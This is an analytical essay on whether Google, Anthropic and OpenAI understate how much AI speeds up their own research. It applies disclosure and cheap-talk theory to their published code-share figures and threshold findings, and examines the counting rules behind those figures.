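# AI developers' public claims about internal AI use as evidence on whether they understate AI research speedups

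## The claims, and the hypothesis they seem to contradict

AI developers now use their models to write software, launch and monitor training runs and analyse the results, and each resulting model helps build the next. The far end of this process is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and develop their own successors. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all say they have not reached it. How much AI already speeds up their research is harder to establish. Governments have reason to ask, because faster progress leaves them less time to prepare for each generation of models, but outsiders have few ways to check. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) points out that the companies use new systems internally first, so substantial automation could happen without anyone outside seeing it. Its co-authors include OpenAI's chief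 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

One hypothesis is that AI developers understate how much AI speeds up their research, because a high figure would bring regulation or costly safety duties and outsiders cannot check the figures. Yet the same companies advertise how much of their work AI does. Google's chief executive gave customers a striking figure in Pichai's *Cloud Next '26* (2026), a post for the company's annual cloud conference. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark gave several more in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay that ends with proposals to policymakers. On 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Pachocki published his own post that weekend.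 According to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), he warned of the dangers of the acceleration, asked companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.

More figures followed in the autumn. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, came out in November. Google, meanwhile, had changed its measure. By October Pichai was calling his own April figure "meaningless", because AI by then influenced every piece of code the company touched; Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* carried the remark. He turned to measures of output after the launch of Argon, a Gemini 4 model that Google's engineers use for coding. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* has the version he gave in an interview, and The Free Press Journal's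 *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* the version he gave investors. The main claims are these:

| Company | Date | Figure | Where stated | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | April 2026 | AI generates 75% of new code; engineers approve it | Conference post, Pichai | Cloud customers |
| Anthropic | March 2026 | Median of 130 research staff estimates 4× output with AI | Essay, Anthropic | Policymakers |
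| Anthropic | May 2026 | Claude, its model, wrote over 80% of merged code | Essay, Anthropic | Policymakers |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | AI completes 26% of research and development work under high-level supervision | Company post, cited by Chan and colleagues | General public |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | "Research intern" achieved; 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Research post, OpenAI | General public |
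| Google | October 2026 | 30% more code submissions and a third fewer reversals in four weeks of Argon | Interview, Mint | General public |
| Google | Third-quarter results, 2026 | Chrome, Ads and Search teams ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors | Earnings call, The Free Press Journal | Investors |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone | Research report, OpenAI | General public |

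### The understatement hypothesis

The understatement hypothesis is the claim that AI developers report less AI-driven research acceleration than they are experiencing, to avoid regulation or costly safety duties. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) argues that automated research could advance AI capabilities faster than anyone develops safeguards for them, and that human institutions may not speed up to match. Anyone who accepts that argument will treat evidence of acceleration as a reason to intervene. The paper recommends that policymakers consider mandatory reporting of standard indicators and outside evaluation, and that they prepare ways to constrain an AI-driven acceleration before it starts. A company that expected such measures and disliked them would have a reason to report less acceleration than it had measured.

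The hypothesis has a broad form and a narrow form. In the broad form, developers play down every public sign that AI is doing their work. Pichai's post and the OpenAI announcement are some evidence against this, since neither company was obliged to publish. In the narrow form, developers play down only the figures that trigger duties or scrutiny, and may advertise the rest. A company doing this could publish a very high share of AI-written code, as long as that figure had no consequences and some other figure did. Whether the table counts against the narrow form therefore depends on how the published figures relate to the ones with consequences.

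### Code share, uplift and research speedup

Three quantities are easy to confuse. Code share is the percentage of new or merged code that a company attributes to AI, by its own counting rule ("merged" code is code that has entered the company's main codebase). Uplift is how many times as much a person produces with AI as without it. Research speedup is the factor by which AI shortens the time a company needs for a given amount of AI progress.

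In an invented example, a researcher's project used to take ten working days. She spent four days writing code, five waiting for training runs to finish, and one deciding what to try and reading the results. Now AI writes all of the code, so her code share is 100%, and she needs only half a day to direct and check it, so her coding goes eight times as fast. Her own labour per project has dropped from five days to a day and a half. If she can fill the waiting time with other projects, and has the computing power to run them, her uplift is about 3.3. But each project still takes six and a half days, so if every project builds on the result of the one before, the research goes only about 1.5 times as fast.

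This calculation uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: if AI speeds up a fraction p of the elapsed time by a factor s, the whole goes faster by 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). Here p is 0.4 and s is 8. Even instant coding would bring the speedup only to 1.67, because six days of waiting and thinking remain. The speedup also depends heavily on how long the work that AI doesn't speed up takes. With the same AI, it would be 2.4 if the training runs took one day instead of five, and 1.1 if they took thirty, although AI would write 100% of the researcher's code in every case.

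Real companies show the same gap. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once engineers using Claude began merging far more code. OpenAI says computing power is another limit and warns that overall progress "likely won't keep pace" with its activity figures.

### Thresholds, system cards and threshold findings

The figures that have consequences appear mostly in safety documents. Each leading developer has written a safety framework, which commits it in advance to certain precautions. These frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of capability or speedup at which further safeguards or reports are due, though the wording varies by company. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's safety and capabilities. An outsider would look there, or in a separate risk report, for the threshold finding, which is the company's published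 judgement on whether the model has reached a threshold. Some evidence appears in both policy essays and safety documents. Anthropic's policy essay presents its poll of 130 staff as a sign of acceleration, and the system card for one of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, describes the poll's method.

OpenAI's September post gives an example of the disruption that even a possible threshold crossing can cause. On 7 August 2026, the company had preliminary evidence that Astra, its newest model, might have reached the critical level for cyberattack capability in its framework. It moved Astra into more secure research environments, and in the following week the computing power used for Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2% within the workloads OpenAI analysed. Researchers used most of the freed capacity for other models, so the total hardly changed. The case concerns cyber capability, not research speedup.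 It gives mixed support to the motive for understating speedups, because the restriction disrupted work on the most valuable model but the research organisation as a whole lost little.

Another difficulty with thresholds for AI research is that, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), faster progress meets the companies' own formulations only if AI is driving it. When computing power jumps at the same time, a company can credit the hardware, and that explanation can be plausible. OpenAI's experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026 as the use of coding agents spread, but OpenAI notes that its available computing power had also grown significantly. AI-attributable acceleration, the part of any faster progress that a company credits to AI and not to staff, computing power or human ideas, is therefore partly a matter of judgement. If the narrow form of the hypothesis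 is right, this is an obvious place for a company to understate AI's contribution. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes setting thresholds on the rate of progress, whatever its source, since biological and cyber risks rise with it in any case, and this would remove the temptation.

### Three rival explanations

A reader of the table who doubts the understatement hypothesis has three other ways to account for it.

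The companies are candid in some ways. Favaro and Clark qualify their own best numbers, saying that the eightfold rise in code per engineer since 2024 is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, and that the true uplift in March was probably somewhat below the staff's fourfold estimate. OpenAI goes further and wants the law to require it and its competitors to track progress towards RSI publicly. But OpenAI reserves the right to protect proprietary information, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. Favaro and Clark's caveats are also ambiguous as evidence, because both an honest company and one that understates its speedup would qualify its figures downwards.

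A second explanation is that the companies overstate what AI does for them, to impress investors and customers. Pichai presented the 75% figure to people who buy Google's AI tools, in a passage about Google being "customer zero" for its own technology. OpenAI repeated its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in *The work now within reach*, a business essay that argues that better models expand what customers can afford to do. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The "research intern" claim has a similar weakness. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had set the September 2026 deadline the previous October, and Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) remarks that the company chose the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded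 the result. One company could overstate to customers and understate to regulators, using different figures, and on the narrow form of the hypothesis it would have reason to do both.

The third explanation doesn't require any distortion. A high code share and a modest research speedup may both be true, as they are for the researcher with the ten-day project. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), research output tends to rise by less than the uplift on human tasks, because labour is only one part of research. In OpenAI's November report, agents succeeded on their own in 79% of training-run monitoring tasks but only 25% of tasks involving code for its inference and serving systems (the software that runs finished models for users). Naam interprets the internal data from OpenAI and Google as showing that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than popular forecasts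 assume. The size of the speedup is still uncertain, though, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* acknowledges that almost no evidence exists on how strongly research productivity responds to better AI.

That gap in the evidence makes the third explanation hard to distinguish from the narrow form. Under both, we would expect large code shares in public posts and small speedups in safety documents, so we can't use the published figures to tell them apart without an estimate of the speedup from outside the company.

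### What the evidence can test

Disclosure theory, the branch of economics and accounting that studies what firms choose to publish, can test whether the narrow form makes sense as a strategy. Investors and regulators read the same announcements, so a firm that pleases one group may alarm the other. The theory cannot show that any company behaves this way.

The counting rules behind the code shares also matter because a company may be able to reach 75% or 80% with little change in how fast it does research. If so, publishing the share doesn't reveal its research speedup, and the openness in the table is weak evidence against understatement. Experiments and field studies of programmers who use AI provide the missing outside estimate, to the extent that results from other workplaces apply to an AI company. If they suggest a speedup well above what the companies report, the third explanation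 becomes much less plausible.

The companies' measurements of automated research are closer to the research speedup in dispute than the share of code written by AI is, so they can show whether companies remain candid as the figures become more sensitive. Safety documents provide the most direct test of the narrow form of the hypothesis, because they commit the company to a judgement with consequences, which outside reviewers have sometimes examined. Companies' conduct is evidence about their motives. We would expect a company that feared new duties to lobby against them and time its disclosures carefully. A public request for mandatory reporting is hard to reconcile with that fear, unless the company expects the rules to burden its rivals more.

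## What disclosure theory predicts when investors and regulators read the same figure

The understatement hypothesis resembles an older idea in accounting research, the political cost hypothesis, of which Watts and Zimmerman (1978) gave an early statement in *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards*. Political costs are the losses a company expects from regulators, legislators or public pressure if its figures look alarming. For an industrial firm the alarming figure is usually profit, since a large and very profitable company is an easy target for new taxes or price controls. In the understatement hypothesis, research speedup takes the place of profit. Watts and Zimmerman combined political costs with taxes, regulation, managers' pay and bookkeeping costs, and predicted that large firms would support a new accounting standard that lowered their reported earnings.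 Other firms would oppose it if the extra bookkeeping cost enough to make lobbying worthwhile. They tested this on companies' submissions to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, about a proposal to adjust accounts for inflation, and the results were consistent with the theory. But the test covered only which rules firms wanted, and arguing openly for a rule that lowers reported profit is much milder than reporting a lower number than the one the firm measured.

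### Withholding news when publishing is costly

A company that fears political costs could say nothing, but whether that helps depends on how readers interpret its silence. Suppose companies can withhold information but can't lie. Readers expect a company with good news to publish it, so they assume a silent company's news is worse. A company with middling news then publishes to avoid being mistaken for one of the worst. That makes the remaining silent companies look even worse, and the process continues until nearly every company has published. Economists had worked this out by 1981. If it held in practice, no company could gain by hiding its speedup.

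In 1983 the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia showed that a cost of publishing stops the process partway. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015), a set of lecture slides on Verrecchia's model, describes this cost as the harm a firm suffers when competitors or others can use what it reveals. Losses from giving rivals useful information are called proprietary costs. When firms face such costs, a silent firm may have bad news, or fairly good news that isn't worth the cost of publishing. Readers can't tell which, so they discount a silent firm less than they would if publishing were free. In Verrecchia's model, firms stay silent when their news falls below a single cut-off, which rises with the cost.

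Suijs (1999), in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, gives an example in which a firm's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and publishing it costs c. If all firms below some value d stay silent, investors value a silent firm at the group's average, d/2. A firm worth exactly d must be indifferent between publishing, which leaves it with d − c, and staying silent, which leaves it with d/2, so d = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, the least valuable fifth of firms stay silent, and with a cost of 0.5 or more, all firms do.

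This kind of withholding would make the published record overstate the industry's research speedup, contrary to the understatement hypothesis. Investors welcome a high speedup, so the companies that keep quiet would be those with unimpressive figures.

### An opponent who acts on the figure

*Voluntary disclosure with a strategic opponent* (Wagenhofer, 1990) added to disclosure theory an opponent that can hurt the firm. As Suijs restates the model, publishing is free, but the opponent takes an action that is costly to the firm whenever it believes the firm's value is above some level K. The opponent is typically a competitor. If it is instead a regulator, and the firm's news is its research speedup, the cost is a political cost and K works like a threshold for regulatory action.

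Suppose the range is again 0 to 1, K is 0.7, and the regulator's action costs the company 0.5. In one stable outcome, companies below 0.4 and those from 0.7 to 0.9 stay silent, and the rest publish. The silent companies average 0.4, so investors value each of them at 0.4, and the regulator doesn't act because 0.4 is below K. A company at 0.6 publishes, and investors value it at 0.6. A company at 0.8 stays silent because publishing would trigger the regulator's action and leave it with 0.3 instead of 0.4. A company at 0.95 publishes despite the penalty because it still ends up with 0.45.

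The companies just above the regulator's level are therefore the ones that hide by staying silent. This works only because weak companies are silent too, so the regulator can't tell which silent companies are hiding. If the regulator learned that the weak companies would have spoken up, it could infer that the silent ones were above its level.

The theory allows this outcome but does not predict it. In Wagenhofer's model, full disclosure is always a possible equilibrium because readers assume the worst of any company that stays silent, while partial disclosure is an equilibrium only for some combinations of K and the penalty. When Suijs adds a fixed cost of publishing, full disclosure is no longer an equilibrium. Weak companies may then pay to publish their low figures because the regulator acts against those that stay silent. With K at 0.5, a publishing cost of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.8,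 only companies with figures between 0.5 and 0.7 stay silent. In that case, a low published speedup is accurate, and a regulator should worry about companies that have published no figure.

All these models assume that whatever a firm publishes is true. Suijs mentions auditing as one justification for this assumption. There is no settled equivalent of an audit for an AI company's estimate of its own research speedup, so the theory also has to cover claims that might be false.

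### One unverifiable claim, two audiences

Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that are free to make, bind nobody and can't be verified. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) worked out when such statements can still carry information. In their model, a speaker knows which of two states is true. Two listeners each choose an action based on their beliefs about the state, and both actions affect the speaker. A truthful claim is credible if, in either state, the combined effect of the listeners' reactions gives the speaker no reason to lie.

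In a version for an AI company, the company knows whether its research speedup is high or low and makes one public claim. Investors who believe "high" provide more money. Regulators who believe "high" impose duties. If everyone believes "low", nothing happens and the company gets zero. The gain from investors is usually smaller when the speedup is really low, because later results disappoint them and they withdraw some of their support. The numbers here are invented, in arbitrary units:

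| Situation | Net effect of being thought "high" when the speedup is high | Net effect of being thought "high" when it is low | What the company claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two pulls balance | 10 − 6 = +4 | 3 − 5 = −2 | The truth |
| Regulators matter more | 10 − 14 = −4 | 3 − 5 = −2 | "Low", whatever the truth |
| Investors matter more | 10 − 6 = +4 | 7 − 5 = +2 | "High", whatever the truth |

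In the balanced case, the company would not reliably tell the truth to either audience alone. It would always say "high" to investors, because that gains it 10 or 3, and never to regulators, because that loses it 6 or 5. A public claim brings both reactions, so the company gains from saying "high" only when it is true. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a firm that wants a high bond rating from one audience and low wage demands from another.

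When regulators matter more to the company than investors do, it understates its speedup. A reader who knows the company's payoffs learns nothing from a report of "low" and ignores it. Understatement can therefore mislead only readers who misjudge the company's motives or don't consider them.

The same framework shows when a company would rather stay silent. Suppose that, without an announcement, investors already invest as if the speedup were high and regulators hold off as if it were low. In the balanced case, a truthful claim brings a fast company 4 and a slow one 0, while silence brings them 10 and 3. The company will stay silent even though both audiences would have believed it. A company may also confide in one audience. If investors would punish a false "high" so severely that a slow company lost 1 by claiming it, they could trust what the company told them privately. But if a fast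 company would lose 14 to regulation, it would not make the same claim in public. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and they generally expect the speaker to inform the friendly audience privately and tell the other nothing. Investors may therefore have seen a figure even when regulators see no public one.

Shading requires a range of possible answers and some penalty for lying, such as the risk that staff or later evidence will expose it. Suppose a company gains 1 from investors for each point of speedup they believe in, loses 3 to regulatory duties for each point regulators believe in, and loses 2x² for misreporting by x points. It then understates by (3 − 1)/4, or half a point, so it reports a true speedup of 2.0 as 1.5. Readers who know all this add the half point back. The company still understates, because they would read an honest report of 2.0 as 2.5. If it gained 5 per point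 from investors instead of 1, it would overstate by half a point.

Gigler (1994), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures*, studied a firm with reasons both to overstate and to understate the size of its market. Raghunandan (2015) sets out the model in lecture slides titled *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)*. The firm knows the size of its market and needs to raise a fixed sum by selling shares. It wants investors to think the market is large, so that it can sell a smaller stake, and a rival to think the market is small, so that the rival produces less. Private statements to either are uninformative, because the firm would always overstate the market to investors and understate it to the rival. A public statement can be informative, but the firm can credibly announce only a range, not an exact figure.

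An example using the model's formulas shows why. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 20, and the firm needs to raise about 8.1. If it announces "above 15", investors ask for 23% of the shares and the rival produces 5.8 units. If it announces "below 15", investors ask for 45% and the rival produces 4.2 units. A firm with demand of exactly 15 keeps the same profit either way. Firms with higher demand prefer to say "above" and firms with lower demand prefer "below", so both tell the truth. A two-range claim like this works only when the firm needs to raise between about 6.3 and 11.0. If it needs less, it cares mostly about the rival and would always claim low demand, and if it needs more, it would always claim high demand.

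Proprietary costs can therefore make a firm's statements more believable, although in Verrecchia's model they lead firms to stay silent. *Disclosure-Disciplining Mechanisms*, a later paper in the *Accounting Review*, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that managers report truthfully when their wish to lower the cost of capital balances their wish to mislead competitors, and that the threat of shareholder lawsuits adds credibility only under certain circumstances. The general idea has some laboratory support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play cheap-talk games and found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes what the sender communicates.

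Regulators may not react to the percentage of code that AI writes. If only customers and investors do, nothing in these models restrains exaggeration. A threshold finding also differs from a code share because publishing one can itself oblige the company to act. Farrell and Gibbons discuss a close parallel in accounting methods. During the inflation of the 1970s, many American firms could have cut their tax bills by calculating profit as if they were selling their newest, most expensive stock first, and economists were puzzled that so many were reluctant to switch. The two-audience explanation is that the method also lowers reported profit, and firms like the stock market to think profits are high. The tax bill depends on the reported number and not just on what the tax authority believes, so this isn't cheap talk. Firms sometimes pay real money to look better to investors, and an AI company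 might likewise accept extra safety duties if investors would be impressed that it had crossed the threshold.

### What the three hypotheses predict

Applying these models to AI companies takes some care. Stocken's (2012) survey of the field, *Strategic Accounting Disclosure*, sorts models by whether firms must be truthful but may withhold information, may say anything at no cost, or may misreport at a cost. He stresses that a firm's best policy depends on the details of its environment, and concludes that general rules still need research. The models were built for firms reporting to investors. In the simpler ones everyone knows what the firm wants, whereas the motives of AI companies are in dispute. Farrell and Gibbons also leave out reputation, which could keep a company honest when lying would benefit it in the short run. Suijs notes that a firm's private information in his model can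 be anything that fits on a single scale, so it can't cover both quality and costs. This matters especially here because the narrow form of the hypothesis depends on two scales, one for the figure a company advertises and one for the figure it plays down.

The payoff table can still be applied to each figure separately, and the hypotheses then differ on which figures carry a regulatory penalty. In the broad form, regulators react to any sign that AI is doing the work, so code shares and threshold findings both belong in the row where regulators matter more. In the narrow form, only threshold findings belong there. The code share carries no penalty, and the company advertises it. A candid company publishes what it measured, whether because the incentives from investors and regulators balance, because it values its reputation, or because its managers think it right.

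| | Code share | Threshold finding | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad form | Unpublished, or played down | "Not reached", even when internal evidence suggests otherwise | Unforced publication of a high code share |
| Narrow form | High and prominent | "Not reached", with doubtful cases resolved downwards | A finding of "reached" that brings costly duties |
| Candour | Whatever the company measured | Follows the evidence, so sometimes "reached" or "cannot rule out" | A finding well below what outsiders estimate |

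The narrow form of the understatement hypothesis and candour predict the same claim whenever a candid company's speedup really is below the threshold. If a company settles doubtful cases in favour of a lower speedup, the evidence would be mainly in the reasoning behind its findings.

A company that dislikes regulation also has a reason to be open, since voluntary disclosure may weaken the case for compulsory rules. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019) give the example of the debate over insufficient transparency in the hedge fund industry. In 2007 a former head of the American securities regulator said that hedge fund regulation was on the horizon, and that the only question was whether the government would be the one to impose it. An AI company worried about political costs might publish a code share to show that the industry is already transparent and head off a similar debate. This fits the narrow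 form well, and it makes the broad form somewhat less likely to produce silence than the payoff table implies.

### How far a published code share should move a reader

Bayes' rule turns these predictions into a rough estimate of how strong the evidence from one publication is. Suppose the broad form, the narrow form and candour each start with a probability of one third. A company whose true code share is high would publish it with probability 0.1 under the broad form and 0.9 under either of the others. If the company publishes, multiplying each starting probability by the chance of publication gives 0.033, 0.3 and 0.3. Dividing each by their total, 0.633, gives posterior probabilities of about 0.05, 0.47 and 0.47. Publication therefore makes the broad form much less likely but leaves the narrow form and candour equally likely.

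These inputs are illustrative, and some matter more than others:

| Inputs | Broad form | Narrow form | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Broad-form company publishes with probability 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Starting probability of 0.8 on the broad form, 0.1 on each of the others | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Candid company publishes with probability 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

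The second row might apply if the code share were bound to leak, or if a company that disliked regulation published it to prevent regulation. In the last row, a candid company sometimes leaves the code share out because it thinks the number is misleading. Publication is then slightly stronger evidence for the narrow form than for candour. Someone who began almost certain of the broad form should still take it seriously after one publication. A second company's code share is weaker evidence than the first's, because companies copy each other's announcements. Adding a fourth possibility, that the company overstates to impress customers and would also publish with probability 0.9, lowers the probabilities of the narrow form and candour to 0.32 each.

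Threshold findings can help separate the narrow form from candour, but "reached" is much stronger evidence than "not reached". Suppose a company that understates, in either form, reports "not reached" 95% of the time. Suppose also that outsiders think there is a 30% chance that the true speedup is past the threshold, so a candid company reports "not reached" 70% of the time. If the starting probabilities are 0.47 for candour, 0.47 for the narrow form and 0.05 for the other form, a finding of "reached" raises the probability of candour to 0.84, while a finding of "not reached" raises the probability of the narrow form only to 0.54.

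The second result depends heavily on the outsiders' 30% estimate of the chance of a crossing. If they put it at 5%, a candid company would report "not reached" just as often as an understating one, so the finding would not help them distinguish the two. If they put it at 80%, the same finding would lead them to assign a probability of 0.76 to the narrow form and 0.16 to candour.

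## What the published shares of AI-written code measure

A high share of AI-written code is evidence against the broad form of the understatement hypothesis, but how strong that evidence is depends on which code the company included in the total and how it determined how much of it AI wrote. Anthropic has explained some of these decisions, and Google has explained very little.

### Google's figures from 2024 to 2026

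Google's parent company, Alphabet, has given most of its figures to investors. Pichai (2024) gave the first on an earnings call on 29 October 2024. Two more came from answers to analysts in Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025) and *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), and Pichai gave the rest in his April 2026 conference post.

| Period | Share | Speaker and audience | What the speaker described |
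|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | More than 25% | Pichai, to investors | New code that AI generates and engineers review and accept |
| April 2025 | Well over 30% | Pichai, to an analyst | Checked-in code that "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions" |
| Autumn 2025 | 50% | Pichai, looking back in April 2026, to cloud customers | New code that AI generates and engineers approve |
| February 2026 | About 50% | Anat Ashkenazi, finance chief, to an analyst | Code that coding agents write and engineers review |
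| April 2026 | 75% | Pichai, to cloud customers | New code that AI generates and engineers approve |

A high figure was useful to Google on most of these occasions. McKenna (2024), reporting the first figure in *Fortune*, noted that some people accused the technology giants of promoting AI on earnings calls while spending heavily and showing no gains in productivity or savings. Google's statement to investors that AI generated a quarter of all its new code was a concrete reply to that criticism. In February 2026, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked how Alphabet would find savings to help fund its investments, which the company expected to reach $175–185 billion that year, about twice the 2025 total. Ashkenazi cited the code share as one example of efficiency. Google gave the 75% figure in its sales pitch to cloud customers, described earlier.

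Google does not specify in any of these statements whether it counts characters, lines or whole changes. Pichai came closest to giving a counting rule in April 2025, when he recalled his earlier figure as 25% of checked-in code, meaning code that engineers have added to the shared codebase, and said that this code "involves" people accepting AI suggestions. He may have meant that AI suggestions made up a quarter of the code or, more loosely, that a quarter of the code arrived in changes where an engineer had accepted at least one suggestion, however short.

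The press reported the remark in several ways. Digital Watch's *Google boosts AI in coding and cloud growth* (2025) reported that AI helped write over 30% of Google's code, and also that developers accepted suggestions in nearly one of every three code changes. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) turned the figure into a share of employees, reporting that more than 30% accepted AI-suggested code. These are very different claims. If 30% of engineers accepted suggestions and got a fifth of their code that way, AI would have written only 6% of the company's code, assuming all engineers write equal amounts.

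The five figures also may not be comparable. In 2025 Pichai was describing engineers who accept suggestions as they work, while Ashkenazi was describing agents, which can carry out a whole coding task. Her "about 50%" matches the level that Pichai later gave for the previous autumn, and eleven weeks after her answer he announced 75%. The share may have risen 25 points in that time, Ashkenazi may have repeated an old number, or the two executives may have been counting different things. Google's statements don't show which explanation is right, so the table is a poor basis for estimating how fast the share of AI-written code grew there.

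Even if the rule for counting AI-written code stays the same, the share doesn't measure how much code a company produces. Suppose AI's share rises from 25% to 75%. If the company produces as much code as before, its engineers now write a third as much as they used to. If the engineers write as much as before, the company's total output has tripled. A reader who knows only the share can't tell which of these happened, or whether the change was somewhere in between.

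Pichai's figure doesn't specify whose AI wrote the code either. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*, Google's engineers use the company's own Gemini models, but *Business Insider* had reported that some staff at Google DeepMind may also use Anthropic's Claude Code. The Decoder suggested they did so because Google had no real alternative yet. The report is secondhand and concerns only some staff. It makes the 75% a slightly weaker advertisement for Google's tools but doesn't affect the figure as a measure of how much code AI writes.

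Google has since moved away from the measure. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), a week after the 75% announcement, Pichai's prepared remarks described engineers directing groups of agents and building faster, but gave no share. In July, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, again gave no share and instead described a Chrome browser team that was on track to finish a two-year project in three months by having AI models restructure existing code. This was a projection for a single project that Google chose to mention. By October, as described earlier, he was calling the 75% figure meaningless.

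### One month's code under different counting rules

An invented example shows how much the rule matters. A team of ten engineers adds 20,000 lines to the company's codebase in a month. An AI agent wrote 12,000 of them, which the company's logging system recorded. The engineers pasted in another 1,000 lines from a chatbot, but the system didn't record these. They typed 4,000 lines themselves, and a non-AI tool generated the other 3,000 from templates.

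The team also produced 30,000 lines of one-off scripts and experiments that it never merged into the codebase, and AI wrote 28,500 of those. The 20,000 merged lines came in 100 changes, 85 of which contained some AI code. All ten engineers used AI at least once.

| Counting rule | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Logged AI lines among all merged lines | 12,000 / 20,000 | 60% |
| All AI lines among merged lines, leaving out the template tool's | 13,000 / 17,000 | 76% |
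| Merged changes that contain any AI code | 85 / 100 | 85% |
| All AI lines, with scripts and experiments included and the template tool's lines left out | 41,500 / 47,000 | 88% |
| Engineers who used AI code | 10 / 10 | 100% |

A company could publish any of these as a measure of how much of its code AI writes. The share also depends on when the code is counted. If the logging system records AI code when an engineer accepts it, the count includes code she later deletes. If the engineers had accepted 6,000 more lines from the agent and deleted them before merging, the logged share would be 18,000 out of 26,000, or 69%, although the finished code would be the same.

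The share can also rise without the AI taking over any more of the engineers' work. Suppose that in the following month the team does everything it did before and also has the agent clean up old code, which adds 20,000 logged lines. Under the strictest rule, the share rises from 60% to 80% (32,000 of 40,000 lines), but the engineers still type 4,000 lines.

### Anthropic's strict and loose figures

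According to a footnote in Anthropic's policy essay, the "more than 80%" for May 2026 is the share of lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. This rule resembles the strictest one in the example and has the same two weaknesses, both of which lower Claude's measured share. Anthropic admits that its attribution system has gaps, so it misses some of Claude's code. The lines it doesn't attribute to Claude also include automatically generated code and other material that no person wrote by hand.

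Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code. According to the footnote, this estimate includes scripts and experimental code, which people often run once and discard. Such code is a natural job to give to an AI, so including it raises the share. The footnote also includes the 80% figure and the reason the two differ, which is more than Google has offered. But it doesn't include the size of the attribution gaps or the amount of automatically generated code, so an outsider can't correct the 80% figure.

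The starting point may be less reliable than the end point. Anthropic puts Claude's share of its code in the low single digits before February 2025, when it launched Claude Code, the tool that lets Claude write and run code by itself. Four months earlier, Pichai had claimed more than 25% for Google. It seems unlikely that a company that builds coding models used AI so much less than Google did, and the difference in counting rules probably explains part of the gap. Before Claude Code, Anthropic's engineers copied Claude's suggestions from a chat window and pasted them into their work. Anthropic doesn't say whether its attribution system could recognise pasted code. If it couldn't, the true share in early 2025 was higher than Anthropic reports, and the rise since then was smaller.

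Anthropic also reports volume, which Google's shares don't measure. It says merged code per engineer rose eightfold. Anthropic adds its own caveat to that figure, and the baseline is also slightly unclear. The body of the essay compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024, while the opening compares it with the average for 2021–2025. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and rose during 2025, so an eightfold rise over the 2021–2025 average would be more than eightfold over 2024.

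Combining the two figures gives a check on the 80%. If a typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote at least 80% of it, the rest is at most 1.6 times the 2024 amount. Taken literally, people could now be writing up to 60% more code by hand than they did in 2024, before Claude took over most of the work. That is hard to believe, especially when one employee quoted in the essay had not written any code for about five months. More likely, much of the remainder is code that Claude wrote but the system failed to attribute to it, or code that other tools generated, or else Claude's share was well above 80%. At 95%, the remainder would be 0.4 times the 2024 amount. The check is rough because the eightfold figure describes a typical engineer, while the 80% covers all code merged at the company.

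Some of the extra code is work that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic presents the project as an example of work that "simply wouldn't have happened otherwise". The fixes belong in the total, but they raise Claude's share in the same way as the clean-up in the invented example, so the 80% doesn't mean that Claude now does 80% of what the engineers used to do.

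Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one obvious reason to pad the count. But staff at an AI company may still use its product as much as possible to learn what it can do and to test it, even where typing the code would have been as quick. And because code takes less effort to produce with AI, engineers may keep code they wouldn't have thought worth writing by hand.

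### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

Before Anthropic had published a strict figure for the share of code written by AI, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made forecasts using the loose one. In a March 2025 interview, he said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Within twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it, with programmers still specifying what the software should do and making the main design decisions.

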